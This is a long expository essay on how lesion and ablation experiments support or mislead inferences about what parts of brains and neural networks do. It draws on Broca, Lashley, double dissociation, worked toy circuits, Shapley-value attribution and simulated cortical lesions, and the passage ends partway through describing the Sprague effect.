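# Inferring function from lesions when networks behave alike but are wired differently

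## What a lesion experiment infers and where wiring enters

A lesion experiment tests what a part of a nervous system does. The investigator destroys or disables the part, or finds a patient in whom a stroke or an operation has already done so, and records which behaviours fail. Neurologists have used this method since the nineteenth century, and some of the best-known claims about the brain rest on it, such as the link between the hippocampus and forming new memories. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use a similar method called ablation, in which they switch off an artificial neuron or a larger component and measure how much worse the network performs.

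The lesioned part, here called a unit, may be a single neuron, a brain region, an artificial neuron or an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information between positions in a text). How losing a unit affects the rest of a network depends on the wiring, which is the set of connections between units and the direction, strength and sign of each. The sign is whether one unit excites or inhibits the next. Topology is the graph of connections alone. For example, two circuits in which neuron A connects to neuron B have the same topology but different wiring if A excites B in one and inhibits it in the other.

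### From a deficit to a function

The reasoning runs in four steps:

1. The intact network performs behaviour X.
2. The investigator removes unit A.
3. The network no longer performs X, or performs it worse.
4. So A contributes to X.

On a modest reading, step 4 adds little to the observation that removing A from this network affected X on this test. Investigators usually also want to know what A did in the intact network, and to infer that they need premises that the experiment does not test.

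One premise is that the remaining units keep working as before. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a philosophical study of how psychologists reason from brain-damaged patients to the normal mind, discusses a closely related assumption, which Alfonso Caramazza called transparency and Max Coltheart called subtractivity. It holds that damage can delete or impair components of the system but cannot add new ones. Davies points out that a patient who learns a workaround does not necessarily violate this assumption, because the workaround may only put old, intact components to a new use. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) argued that a stricter assumption is probably false in general. She called it the "locality" assumption, and it holds that undamaged components keep functioning as they did. She examined three selective impairments (in knowledge of living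 things, in disengaging visual attention and in overt face recognition) and argued that each leads to a more plausible picture of the normal mind once the assumption is dropped. Farah still proposed to learn from damage, but starting from the view that processing is graded, distributed and interactive.

The inference also depends on the premise that no other unit can take over A's role. This premise matters most when X survives the loss of A, because we can then conclude that A has no part in X only if no other unit could have compensated. Partial compensation is harder to detect, since it leaves a small deficit that makes A look like a minor contributor.

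Finally, the deficit has to reflect A's own work and not A's effect on other units. A radio goes silent when its power lead is cut, even though the lead doesn't produce the music. In the brain, damage in one place can disturb a distant, physically intact region, which neurologists call diaschisis. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* lists such indirect effects among the problems that confound the mapping of deficits onto lesions. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (2025) found widespread dysfunction across the cortex in a single patient with a circumscribed lesion on one side of the brain, and concluded that it is difficult to disentangle one region's contribution to the deficit. One patient is weak evidence of how common this is, but the case shows that a small lesion can have widespread effects.

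Each of these premises is an assumption about the wiring. Lesioning A may disturb the other units, depending on what A was sending them, and another unit can replace A only if it has a usable path from the input to the output.

### Three claims in one sentence

"A is for X" can mean that A is necessary for X in this network, that A carries out X, or that any system that does X has a part like A. Writers often shift between these claims, although the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

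The inference closest to the data is that A is necessary for X. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) expresses the result of a lesion study as a conditional, L → S, meaning that if the lesion is present, so is the symptom. Equivalently, if there is no symptom, there is no lesion, which in terms of function means that X requires an intact A. The converse, S → L, is the separate claim that everyone who has lost X has lost A. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction and gives amnesia as a case where the converse fails, since lesions outside the hippocampus can also cause it.

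Even the claim of necessity needs a rider, "with everything else in place". Seghier and Price give logical rules for several ways in which two regions can jointly support a behaviour, and their rules predict different results for the same operations:

| Arrangement | Remove A only | Remove B only | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X needs both A and B | X fails | X fails | X fails |
| Either A or B is enough for X | X survives | X survives | X fails |
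| B blocks X when A is missing | X fails | open | X survives |

Removing only A stops X whether X needs both regions or B blocks X in A's absence. In the second case, removing B as well restores X, which shows that the network can produce X without A. Neuroscientists call this restoration of a lost behaviour by further damage a paradoxical lesion effect. When either region is enough, removing only A leaves X intact, so an investigator may instead overlook A's ability to support X by itself.

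Seghier and Price also quote a broader warning from Grobstein, who had reviewed experiments by Karl Lashley and others. Damage to one part of a nervous system can change a distant part so that circuitry adequate for a function no longer produces the corresponding behaviour. Grobstein concluded that lesions can prove a circuit adequate, by showing which functions survive, but cannot prove one necessary. Seghier and Price think this is too strong. They accept the inference to necessity when the relation between lesion and symptom is consistent over time and across individuals. Even so, they prefer to call a region "critical" rather than "necessary", because "critical" implies only that damage there affects processing and may produce symptoms at some point.

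The claim that A carries out X is about A's own operation, and a deficit supports it only when combined with the premises above. Nearly every test a patient takes draws on some mixture of perception, attention and movement, so damage to one shared function shows up in many tasks at once. Seghier and Price give the example of the posterior inferior parietal cortex, where damage can cause symptoms in several domains. An investigator who ran only one of the affected tasks could easily name the region after it.

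The broadest claim is about any system that does X, and no single lesion bears on it. Cognitive neuropsychologists fill this gap by assuming that all neurologically normal people share the same functional architecture, an assumption that Davies, following Caramazza, calls universality. It allows people to differ in how efficiently a component or pathway works, but counts a missing one as an abnormality. This lets psychologists combine case studies of different patients into one theory. The assumption has come under pressure, and *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) cites growing evidence that people vary in their cognition, in their neural function and anatomy, and in how the first maps onto the second. The assumption also covers only humans, and two artificial networks that started from different random settings have no shared biology to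 justify a similar one.

### Same behaviour, different parts

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input considered while both are intact. For example, a network that sends a signal through one relay at full strength is equivalent to one that splits the signal equally between two relays and then adds the halves together. This equivalence covers only the inputs considered, so two networks that agree on a thousand test items may differ on the next. Functional equivalence is common in biology. *Multistability and metastability* refers to a "principle of functional equivalence" and gives the example of the circuits that generate rhythmic movement, which can produce the same activity from many different combinations of synaptic strengths and neuron properties.

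Within a single network, a loss may go unnoticed because of redundancy or degeneracy. Redundancy means that several units do the same work at the same time, so losing one changes little. Degeneracy means that structurally different units or pathways can produce the same behaviour. In an example from *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a twin-engine boat has redundancy, while a boat with both sails and oars has degeneracy. Usage varies, however. *Degeneracy* reserves the term redundancy for identical components with identical functions, while Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, treat redundancy as inefficiency. In their example, being able to lift a cup with either hand is degeneracy, and using both hands when one would do is redundancy.

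Degenerate parts overlap only partly in what they can do, so the choice of test can decide whether A appears to matter when it is lesioned. Removing the boat's sails on a calm day does not change its speed, because the crew was rowing anyway, but removing them in a good wind clearly slows it. Seghier and Price stress that degeneracy can also exist between individuals. If some people rely on one set of regions for an ability and others on another, damage to the same place will cause symptoms in some patients and none in the rest, and a group average may show no effect.

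### From Broca to ablation

The founding case already contained most of these difficulties. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca presented the brain of a man of fifty-one who had been without speech for twenty-one years. His short report, *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction*, describes a patient who answered every question with the syllable "tan", though he understood almost everything said to him and could move his tongue freely. This is a single dissociation, in which damage removes one ability and spares another. The autopsy showed a cavity the size of a chicken's egg in the left frontal lobe, with softening well beyond it. Broca had to decide which part of this large lesion caused which symptom. He attributed the paralysis of the right limbs to damage in the striate body, deep in the brain. He thought the oldest damage was in the middle of the left frontal lobe,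 and he matched it to roughly the first eleven years of the illness, when the patient had lost only speech.

Broca did not dissect the whole brain of his patient, Leborgne. Later scans of it, discussed in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, showed that the lesion extended into the white matter, the long fibres that connect regions. It affected almost all of the tracts in the upper outer part of the left hemisphere, including two that support language. *Reply* (Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues, 2021) gives similar evidence from 134 stroke patients with fairly circumscribed damage to the left frontal lobe. Damage to Broca's area did not contribute to their long-term speech outcome, but damage to nearby white matter did. Broca may well have been right that the frontal lesion took away his patient's speech, but the disease had also destroyed wiring, and the lost function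 was attributed to the area now named after him.

Lashley, an American psychologist, drew nearly the opposite lesson from rats. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he reported that small cortical lesions produced no symptoms or only brief ones, and that after larger lesions the loss of some habits was proportional to the amount of tissue destroyed and, within wide limits, independent of its location. He called these ideas mass action (performance falls with the total amount of damage) and equipotentiality (any intact part of an area can carry on the function of the lost parts). But he accepted localisation for some abilities. For example, only injury to the visual cortex abolished a rat's habit of telling bright from dark.

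Lashley also cut the fibres between cortical areas and rarely saw any symptom, which he took as evidence against definite paths in the cortex. That inference assumes that no other route could do the same job, which his experiments could not establish. He was more careful about the habits themselves. He remarked that the cells specialised for them might be scattered widely and evenly, or that there might be no specialised cells at all, and the lesion results were consistent with either possibility.

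In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber wanted a stricter test. When a patient like Monsieur Leborgne loses one ability and keeps another, the lost ability might only be the more fragile of the two. Teuber's example, as Davies reconstructs it, was damage to the temporal lobes that impairs telling things apart by sight but not by touch. To show that the temporal lobes matter specifically for vision, one should also find a lesion elsewhere that impairs touch and spares sight. Teuber called this pair of findings a double dissociation. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea to the physician Bouillaud in 1825.

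Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz later answered that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty and that the argument is pragmatic. Davies agrees, treating it as an inference to the best explanation. Bates and colleagues show how an apparent double dissociation can arise from a single shared resource, such as attention. Suppose performance on one task falls in proportion to the resource, while performance on another stays near normal until about 30 per cent of the resource is lost and then drops steeply. A patient who has lost 25 per cent will do better on the second task, and a patient who has lost 70 per cent will do better on the first, although they differ only in how much they have lost. A strict reading of Teuber would exclude this pair because the worse patient is impaired on both tasks, but researchers who judge "high"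 and "low" scores by eye may accept it. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* starts from broader doubts, raised by Young and colleagues, about the reliability of both single and double dissociations.

By the 1980s brain imaging was drawing neuroscientists away from lesions, although, as Joutsa and colleagues note, lesions can link a place in the brain causally to a symptom, while imaging shows only that a region is involved. Computer science had by then borrowed the method. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the term ablation in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built every component of these systems but could not tell how much each contributed, so Newell suggested removing components. He noted that this is informative only if the system can still work to some degree without them. Today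 "ablation study" often means retraining a system without some component and comparing the results. Disabling units in a trained network is closer to a lesion, and it puts the investigator in a position more like Lashley's than Newell's, because nobody chose what each unit would do.

Suppose two laboratories each have one of the functionally equivalent networks described earlier, and each removes a relay it has labelled A. In the network with a single relay, the signal stops and X fails, so the laboratory reports that A is essential. In the other network, the second relay still delivers half the signal, which is enough to trigger the response, so the laboratory reports that X does not depend on A. Both laboratories followed the four steps correctly but reached opposite conclusions about A's function. They could not have predicted this from the behaviour of the intact networks, which was identical.

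## Small circuits that behave alike and fail differently

The two laboratories disagreed because their networks had different wiring. In a small circuit, a reader can work out the result of every possible lesion by hand and see how much of the wiring those results reveal. Each of the five circuits below has three units, A, B and C, an input x that is either 0 or 1, and an output y. When intact, all five give y = x, so they are functionally equivalent.

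| Circuit | A | B | C | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | x | A | B | C |
| Parallel | x | x | x | A or B or C |
| Duplicate | x | x | A or B | C |
| Backup | x | x and not A | A or B | C |
| Disinhibition | always 1 | not A | x | C and not B |

In the chain, A copies the input, B copies A, C copies B and the output copies C. An "or" gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. In the backup circuit, B gives 1 only when x is 1 and A is 0, so it stays at 0 as long as A works. In the disinhibition circuit, A is always on and keeps B off. If B were on, it would block C's signal to the output. Neuroscientists call it "disinhibition" when one unit lets a signal through by suppressing another that would block it.

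A lesioned unit outputs 0 whatever it receives, a choice of replacement value that can itself alter the result. The score is the value of y when x = 1, so 1 means that the behaviour survives and 0 means that it is gone. When x = 0, all five circuits output 0 under every lesion, so this score misses nothing. Three units allow eight lesion sets, including the one in which nothing is removed:

| Units removed | Chain | Parallel | Duplicate | Backup | Disinhibition |
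|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What single lesions miss

Removing any one unit stops the behaviour in the chain but not in the parallel circuit. An investigator who removed one unit at a time would report that the chain has three essential parts and the parallel circuit has none. The report would be badly wrong about what the parallel units do, since each one passes the input to the output all the time and could do the whole job alone. Removing units in pairs would not correct the mistake, because the parallel circuit fails only when all three are gone.

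The duplicate circuit is a milder case. Single lesions show that C is necessary but make A and B look irrelevant, even though removing A and B together disables the circuit just as completely as removing C.

Single lesions can also make a unit appear to do a job it doesn't do. In the disinhibition circuit, removing A or C stops the behaviour and removing B does not. A simple two-step relay, in which A copies x, C copies A and B is connected to nothing, gives the same three results. An investigator would naturally prefer the relay and conclude that A passes the signal to C. Only removing A and B together distinguishes the two circuits, because the relay then fails and the disinhibition circuit still works.

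Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, also questioned whether the classical experimental method of lesioning one place at a time is adequate. They concluded that even simple neuronal systems require lesions of several units at once. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, note that the vast majority of biological perturbation studies had disturbed only one element at a time, often with little visible effect.

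### Two wirings with the same lesion table

The duplicate and backup circuits have identical columns. In the duplicate circuit, A and B are redundant, doing the same work at the same time. In the backup circuit, A does all the work and B is silent until A is gone. So B helps to produce the intact circuit's behaviour in the duplicate circuit but not in the backup circuit, and no combination of lesions can distinguish the two.

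In both circuits, C outputs "A or B". In the duplicate circuit, B equals x, so C outputs "A or x". In the backup circuit, B equals "x and not A", so C outputs "A or (x and not A)". Both expressions equal 1 when A is 1 and x when A is 0. C's output is therefore the same in both circuits whatever happens to A, and removing B leaves C with only A as input in either circuit.

A more powerful experiment doesn't help here. *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) studies what an investigator can learn by holding any units at any chosen values, on as well as off, while seeing only the final output. Part of the motivation came from genetics, where researchers can make a gene overactive as well as disable it.

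Forcing units on distinguishes some circuits that lesions cannot. Suppose A, B and C each copy x, and the output is 1 only when all three are 1. This circuit has the same column of zeros as the chain, because lesioning any unit makes the output 0. But if the investigator holds C at 1 while x is 0, the chain outputs 1 and this circuit outputs 0.

Even this cannot distinguish the duplicate circuit from the backup circuit. Each unit can be left alone, held at 0 or held at 1, which makes 27 combinations for each input, and the two circuits give the same output in all of them. Angluin and colleagues call circuits that agree in every such experiment "behaviorally equivalent". *Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006) introduced this kind of experiment and gave efficient methods for learning certain classes of circuit, such as those that are shallow for their size and whose units each have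 few inputs. But these methods are only meant to find a circuit that is behaviorally equivalent to the target, so an investigator could apply one perfectly and infer the duplicate circuit when the real one was the backup circuit. Angluin and colleagues therefore describe this kind of experiment as giving a learner considerably more power than watching inputs and outputs, but less than experiments that also reveal what every unit does.

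When x = 1 and the circuit is intact, B outputs 1 in the duplicate circuit and 0 in the backup circuit, so one recording of B is enough to tell the circuits apart.

Recordings cannot replace lesions. Swapping the signs of B's two inputs in the backup circuit makes B compute "A and not x" instead of "x and not A". The connections are the same, the circuit still gives y = x, and B is still silent for both values of x while A is intact. Recordings of all three units would therefore be identical in the original and altered circuits. But when A is removed from the altered circuit, B stays silent and the behaviour fails. The two circuits differ only in what B does when A and x have different values, which never happens while the circuit is undamaged.

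*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) makes a related point about causal models with random noise. Even if we know which variables influence which, and how often every combination of values occurs, we cannot tell from this alone what would have happened in a particular case if one variable had been different.

The most informative experiment is to record B before and after removing A. B is on both times in the duplicate circuit, switches on only after the lesion in the backup circuit, and is off both times in the sign-swapped circuit, which is the only one whose output fails. Researchers studying self-repair in language models face the same problem on a much larger scale, because they have to find which of the remaining units changed their activity after an ablation.

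### A second lesion that restores the behaviour

In the disinhibition circuit, removing A abolishes the behaviour although A carries no information about x. Its output is 1 whether the input is 0 or 1. C carries the signal and still follows x perfectly after the lesion. The behaviour fails because B, which A had been keeping off, comes on and blocks the output. Removing B as well restores the behaviour completely. This is the paradoxical lesion effect, and here the recovery requires no learning or new connections.

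A is necessary when the rest of the circuit is intact. But inferring from the deficit that A carries or computes x assumes that the other units keep working as before once A is removed, and B does not. A is like the radio's power lead, except that removing B makes A unnecessary, whereas removing another part of the radio will not bring the sound back.

When x = 1, A keeps B silent in both this disinhibition circuit and the backup circuit, and removing B alone changes nothing in either. Removing A releases B in both. In the backup circuit, B then excites C and rescues the behaviour, but in the disinhibition circuit it blocks the output and destroys the behaviour. Recording the intact circuit or removing B alone would not reveal this difference.

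### Dividing the credit between units

Eight scores for each circuit are easy to read, but the number of lesion sets doubles with every added unit, and a circuit of thirty units has more than a billion. Researchers therefore often want a single number for each unit's contribution across all combinations of lesions. A common choice is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. Keinan and colleagues applied it to lesions in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*.

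To compute it, start with every unit lesioned and put the units back one at a time in some order. Each time a unit goes back in, note how much the score changes. A unit's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. Let N be the set of all n units, and let v(S) be the score when the units in the set S are intact and all the others are lesioned. The value of unit i is then

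φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of units that does not include i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins the units in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those units come before i. With three units, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one unit, and 1/3 when S contains both of the other units.

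In the chain, the score rises only when the last unit goes back in, while in the parallel circuit it rises as soon as the first unit does. Each unit comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so each has a value of 1/3 in both circuits.

In the duplicate and backup circuits, restoring A raises the score only if C is already there and B is not, which happens in one order out of six (C, A, B). Likewise, restoring B raises the score only in the order C, B, A. Restoring C raises the score in the other four orders.

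In the disinhibition circuit, B has a negative value. It lowers the score in the order C, B, A, because C alone has already produced the behaviour and B then blocks it. A raises the score in the two orders where it comes last, and C raises it in every order except B, C, A.

| Circuit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Parallel | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Duplicate | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
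| Backup | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Disinhibition | 1/3 | −1/6 | 5/6 |

The chain and the parallel circuit respond to single lesions in opposite ways, yet they receive the same values because the measure was designed to divide credit fairly, not to distinguish wirings. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies the measure to the neurons of trained networks, lists symmetry among the measure's basic properties, meaning that two neurons that contribute the same to every combination of the others must receive the same value. The values also add up to the score of the intact network, which is 1, so three interchangeable units must receive 1/3 each, whether the network needs all of them or any one of them.

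A unit with a value of 1/3 can thus be a link in a chain, one of three spare copies, or the unit that keeps a blocker off in the disinhibition circuit. An engineer would learn almost nothing from this number alone about whether the network would survive the loss of a unit. No summary of the lesion table can separate the duplicate and backup circuits, because their tables are identical.

Kaufman and colleagues describe two ways to recover some of the detail. One is to measure the interaction between two units by taking the value of the pair, treated as a single unit, and subtracting the value of each unit when the other is lesioned. For any two units, the result is +1/2 in the chain, where neither is useful without the other, and −1/2 in the parallel circuit, where their functions overlap.

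The sign of an interaction is ambiguous too. In the disinhibition circuit, the interaction between B and C is also −1/2, but here it arises because B blocks C's signal. Kaufman and colleagues found a similar case when they reanalysed an experiment on the worm *C. elegans*, in which researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and measured how well the worms moved towards attractive chemicals. The ASH pair had a negative contribution: on average, worms did better without it. Its interaction with ASE, the most important pair, was negative for three of the four chemicals. Kaufman and colleagues interpreted this as mutual suppression rather than overlap, which fits later evidence that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic substances.

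Kaufman and colleagues' other method keeps the whole table by rewriting it as a sum. Let a, b and c be 1 when their units are intact and 0 when they are lesioned. The chain's score is then abc, and the parallel circuit's is a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc. The disinhibition circuit's is c − bc + abc, because C produces the behaviour, B removes it, and A restores it when B and C are both intact. Circuits with different tables have different sums. A sum can have as many terms as there are lesion sets, so for larger systems they keep only the largest terms and lose some accuracy.

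Both methods need results for lesion sets that nobody has tested. For the worm, Kaufman and colleagues had results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight neuron pairs, and predicted the rest with a statistical model. In tests on withheld results, the model explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variation, depending on the chemical. They argue that averaging makes the Shapley values more accurate than the individual predictions, provided that the predictions are unbiased. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method by replacing the single score with the network's full output. For a network that generates pictures of faces, a unit's contribution has the same dimensions as the pictures. This shows in much more detail what each unit affects, but it does not help with the chain and the parallel circuit, because their output is a single number.

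Credit can also be based on what a unit adds to its input, rather than on the damage that a lesion causes. Janzing and colleagues imagine three trains in which a delay to A delays B, and a delay to B delays C. One can ask how much of C's delay would disappear if B had arrived on time, or how much B added to the delay it inherited from A. They call the added part B's intrinsic contribution. By this standard, units B and C in the chain circuit get no credit because they only copy their input, and A in the disinhibition circuit gets none because its output never varies. Lesions give all of these units a positive value. Janzing and colleagues accept both notions as valid, so researchers who report that a unit "contributes" in an ablation study should make clear which one they mean.

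### Connection strengths in linear networks

The units in these circuits are either on or off, and the circuits differ in which units connect to which or in the logic that combines them. Neither feature is essential to the argument. In a linear network, each unit adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight, which is the strength of that connection. With one layer of hidden units between the input and the output, the output is a sum with one term per hidden unit:

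y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here hᵢ is the activity of hidden unit i, and wᵢ is its readout weight, the strength of its connection to the output. The intact network's behaviour fixes the sum, and a lesion removes one term. Many different sets of terms have the same sum, so the behaviour does not determine what the lesion will do.

Suppose that two hidden units both copy the input, so that h₁ = h₂ = x. Two networks with readout weights of (1, 1) and (3, −1) both output 2x:

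| Readout weights | Intact | Without h₁ | Without h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2x | x | x |
| (3, −1) | 2x | −x | 3x |

Removing h₁ halves the output of one network and reverses the output of the other. The two networks have the same topology and the same activity in both hidden units, so no one could have predicted the difference from a connection diagram or a recording of the hidden layer. Any weights of the form (a, 2 − a) give 2x, and removing h₁ leaves (2 − a)x. Depending on a, the same lesion can have any effect, including no effect (a = 0) and total loss (a = 2).

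Even this network can show a kind of paradoxical lesion effect. Let the error be the squared difference from the correct output, 2x. Removing h₁ from the (3, −1) network leaves an output of −x and an error of 9x². Removing h₂ as well leaves an output of 0 and reduces the error to 4x². The second lesion helps because h₂ was offsetting excess output from h₁, which the first lesion had already removed.

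Linear networks are also easier to study than logical circuits in one respect, because their terms add. An investigator who measures the output itself can find every term by lesioning one unit at a time, then predict the result of any combination of lesions. In the five circuits, the "or" and "and not" operations made combined lesions necessary.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights with which a linear network with one hidden layer can do a given task as well as possible. Part of the freedom they found in those weights explains the example. In the intact network the two hidden units are always equal, so their joint activity is always a multiple of (1, 1) and never moves in the direction (1, −1), where one unit goes up and the other goes down. The task therefore doesn't constrain how the readout responds to activity in that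 direction, and any multiple of (1, −1) can be added to the readout weights without changing the behaviour. Adding it twice turns readout weights of (1, 1) into (3, −1). Removing h₁ changes the joint activity from (x, x) to (0, x), which lies partly in the direction (1, −1), so the networks now behave differently. As in the sign-swapped backup circuit, the lesion puts the network into a state that it never enters while intact.

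Evolution or training might favour a single solution, and Braun and colleagues show that some pressures do narrow the choice. Solutions that tolerate random noise in the weights keep hidden activity and readout weights small, which favours (1, 1) over (3, −1). Neither noise in the input nor a demand for good performance on new data has this effect.

But even a network with the smallest possible weights can divide a computation among its hidden units in different ways. Braun and colleagues' formula for such networks shows that the hidden layer can be rotated freely (roughly, its activity can be divided differently between the units) as long as the readout is rotated to match. For the task y = 2x, one solution has two hidden units with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. Another has one unit with incoming and outgoing weights of √2 and a second unit with weights of 0. In both networks, the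 squares of the weights add up to the minimum of 4. Removing the first unit halves the first network's output and reduces the second's to zero. The two networks would look identical under a common comparison method, which measures how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs.

The same freedom exists in networks that are not linear. Braun and colleagues list several changes that leave the behaviour of a ReLU network exactly as it was. (A ReLU unit, common in artificial networks, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.) These changes have different consequences for lesions:

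- Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies means that a lesion of one copy removes only half of the original contribution.
- Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes its activity but not the effect of removing it.
- Adding a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weight produces a unit that may be very active, and may even follow the input closely, although removing it has no effect.

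Braun and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then applied such changes to them. The altered networks behaved exactly like the originals until noise disturbed their weights. Networks with duplicated, rescaled or added neurons then lost accuracy faster, although duplication gave some protection by averaging out the noise. Weight noise is more diffuse than the removal of a unit, so the experiment does not measure lesion effects directly. But it confirms that exactly equivalent networks can respond differently to the same kind of damage.

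### What topology alone settles

Topology does support two firm conclusions about lesions, and they hold whatever the signs and strengths of the connections.

A unit with no directed path to the output cannot affect the output's value, as Angluin and colleagues state for their circuits. Lesioning such a unit therefore leaves the output unchanged, even if the unit is very active.

Second, if a set of units lies across every path from the input to the output, silencing the whole set makes the output independent of the input. Galles and Pearl prove a general version of this in *Axioms of causal relevance* (1997). They model an intervention as giving a variable a fixed value in place of the rule that normally sets it, and leaving all other rules alone, which is exactly what a lesion does in the five circuits. If the fixed variables intercept every path from X to Y, one can write out the rule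 for Y, replace each variable that isn't fixed by its own rule, and continue until only fixed values and outside influences remain. X never appears in the result, so changing X cannot change Y.

In the chain, any single unit is such a set. In the parallel circuit, the set must contain all three units. In the duplicate and backup circuits, C alone is such a set, and so are A and B together. In the disinhibition circuit, C alone is enough. Each of these sets scores 0 in the lesion table.

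After such a lesion the output is stuck at one value whatever the input, but that value may still be correct by chance. If the score had been accuracy on an equal mix of zeros and ones, each of these lesions would have left it at 50 per cent.

Topology cannot show that a unit does matter, because a path can exist without an influence. Galles and Pearl give a small example. Let x and u be 0 or 1, let w = x + 2u, and let y be 1 when w is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing x changes w, and changing w can change y. But x only moves w between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, so it never changes y. They call an irrelevance stable if it follows from the structure and would hold under any change to the rules relating the variables. Here the irrelevance is not stable, because x would affect y if the threshold were slightly lower.

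Other units can also hide a unit's influence. Galles and Pearl therefore call X causally irrelevant to Y only if changing X makes no difference to Y at any fixed values of the other variables. In the backup circuit, removing B has no effect while A is intact, but B is still causally relevant because the output depends on B once A is gone.

A unit can also be important without carrying the signal. In the disinhibition circuit, no path leads from x to A, yet removing A abolishes the behaviour. A does have a path to the output, through B, but in a highly connected network nearly every unit has one. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, a talk abstract from ICNS Hamburg, reports a Shapley analysis of an echo state network, an artificial network whose internal connections are random and fixed. The connections were sparse, but every node could influence other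 nodes, often through intermediate ones. Knowing all the connections did not fully reveal these influences, and knowing only that one node affected another was not very informative, because such effects occurred throughout the network.

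## Simulated damage to anatomically known brain networks

Investigators can infer little about lesions from topology alone, but it is the part of the brain's wiring that anatomists know best. Anatomists have traced fibres between regions in cats and monkeys, and brain scans now give a rougher map for humans. To simulate a lesion, an investigator takes such a map, adds a rule for how activity passes along the connections, then deletes a region and compares the activity of the others before and after. Unlike a surgeon, the investigator can then restore the region and delete another in the same network.

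### Losses that travel along connections

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the network formed by the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. Their model combined the known connections with a rule for how each structure integrates the activity it receives. Researchers had recently used similar rules to relate connections to the spread of activation and to explain various lesion effects. After damaging part of the network, they measured how much activity the other parts lost. They then considered what an investigator would conclude from these losses by each type of inference previously used to assign functions to structures. Every type, including double dissociation, readily led to assigning functions to the wrong structures.

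An invented network of four structures shows how this can happen. M performs task X and N performs task Y, and each needs at least 2 units of activity to work. Both get their activity from A and B, which do the same job of sending out steady excitation that carries no information about either task. In the uneven version, A sends 3 units to M and 1 to N, while B sends 1 to M and 3 to N. In the even version, A and B each send 2 units to M and 2 to N.

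| Version | Intact | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | M 4, N 4 | M 1, N 3 | M 3, N 1 |
| Even | M 4, N 4 | M 2, N 2 | M 2, N 2 |

In the uneven version, removing A stops X but not Y, and removing B stops Y but not X. This double dissociation results only from the strengths of four connections. A and B do the same work, both support both tasks, and the tasks themselves happen elsewhere, though an investigator who found the dissociation would naturally assign X to A and Y to B. The even version has the same topology and behaves identically while intact, yet neither lesion stops either task.

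In a real brain, M and N would pass their own losses on to further structures, so a deficit could arise several steps away from the damage. A deficit that looks specific may therefore mean only that the lesioned region contributes to a hierarchy of interdependent functions, as *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* points out. A triple dissociation, which adds a third region and a third task, has the same problem. That paper argues that, strictly speaking, investigators need the results for all combinations of intact and injured regions to infer what each region contributes. The duplicate and backup circuits show that even a complete set of results may not be enough to identify the mechanism.

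The simulation shows how easily the standard inferences fail when activity spreads as Young and colleagues assumed. It provides no estimate of how many published dissociations are wrong.

### The Sprague effect

An experiment on cats had contradicted the standard logic decades earlier. James Sprague (1966), in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*, found a paradoxical lesion effect. The second lesion was in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that detects visual targets and helps the animal turn towards them. There is one on each side, and each side of the brain deals mainly with the opposite half of the visual field. If the first lesion is on the right, the experiment runs as follows:

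1. The surgeon removes the entire occipito-temporal cortex on the right, which includes the visual areas.
2. The cat stops responding to anything on its left, a deficit known as hemianopia.
3. The surgeon removes the left superior colliculus.
4. The cat responds to things on its left again.

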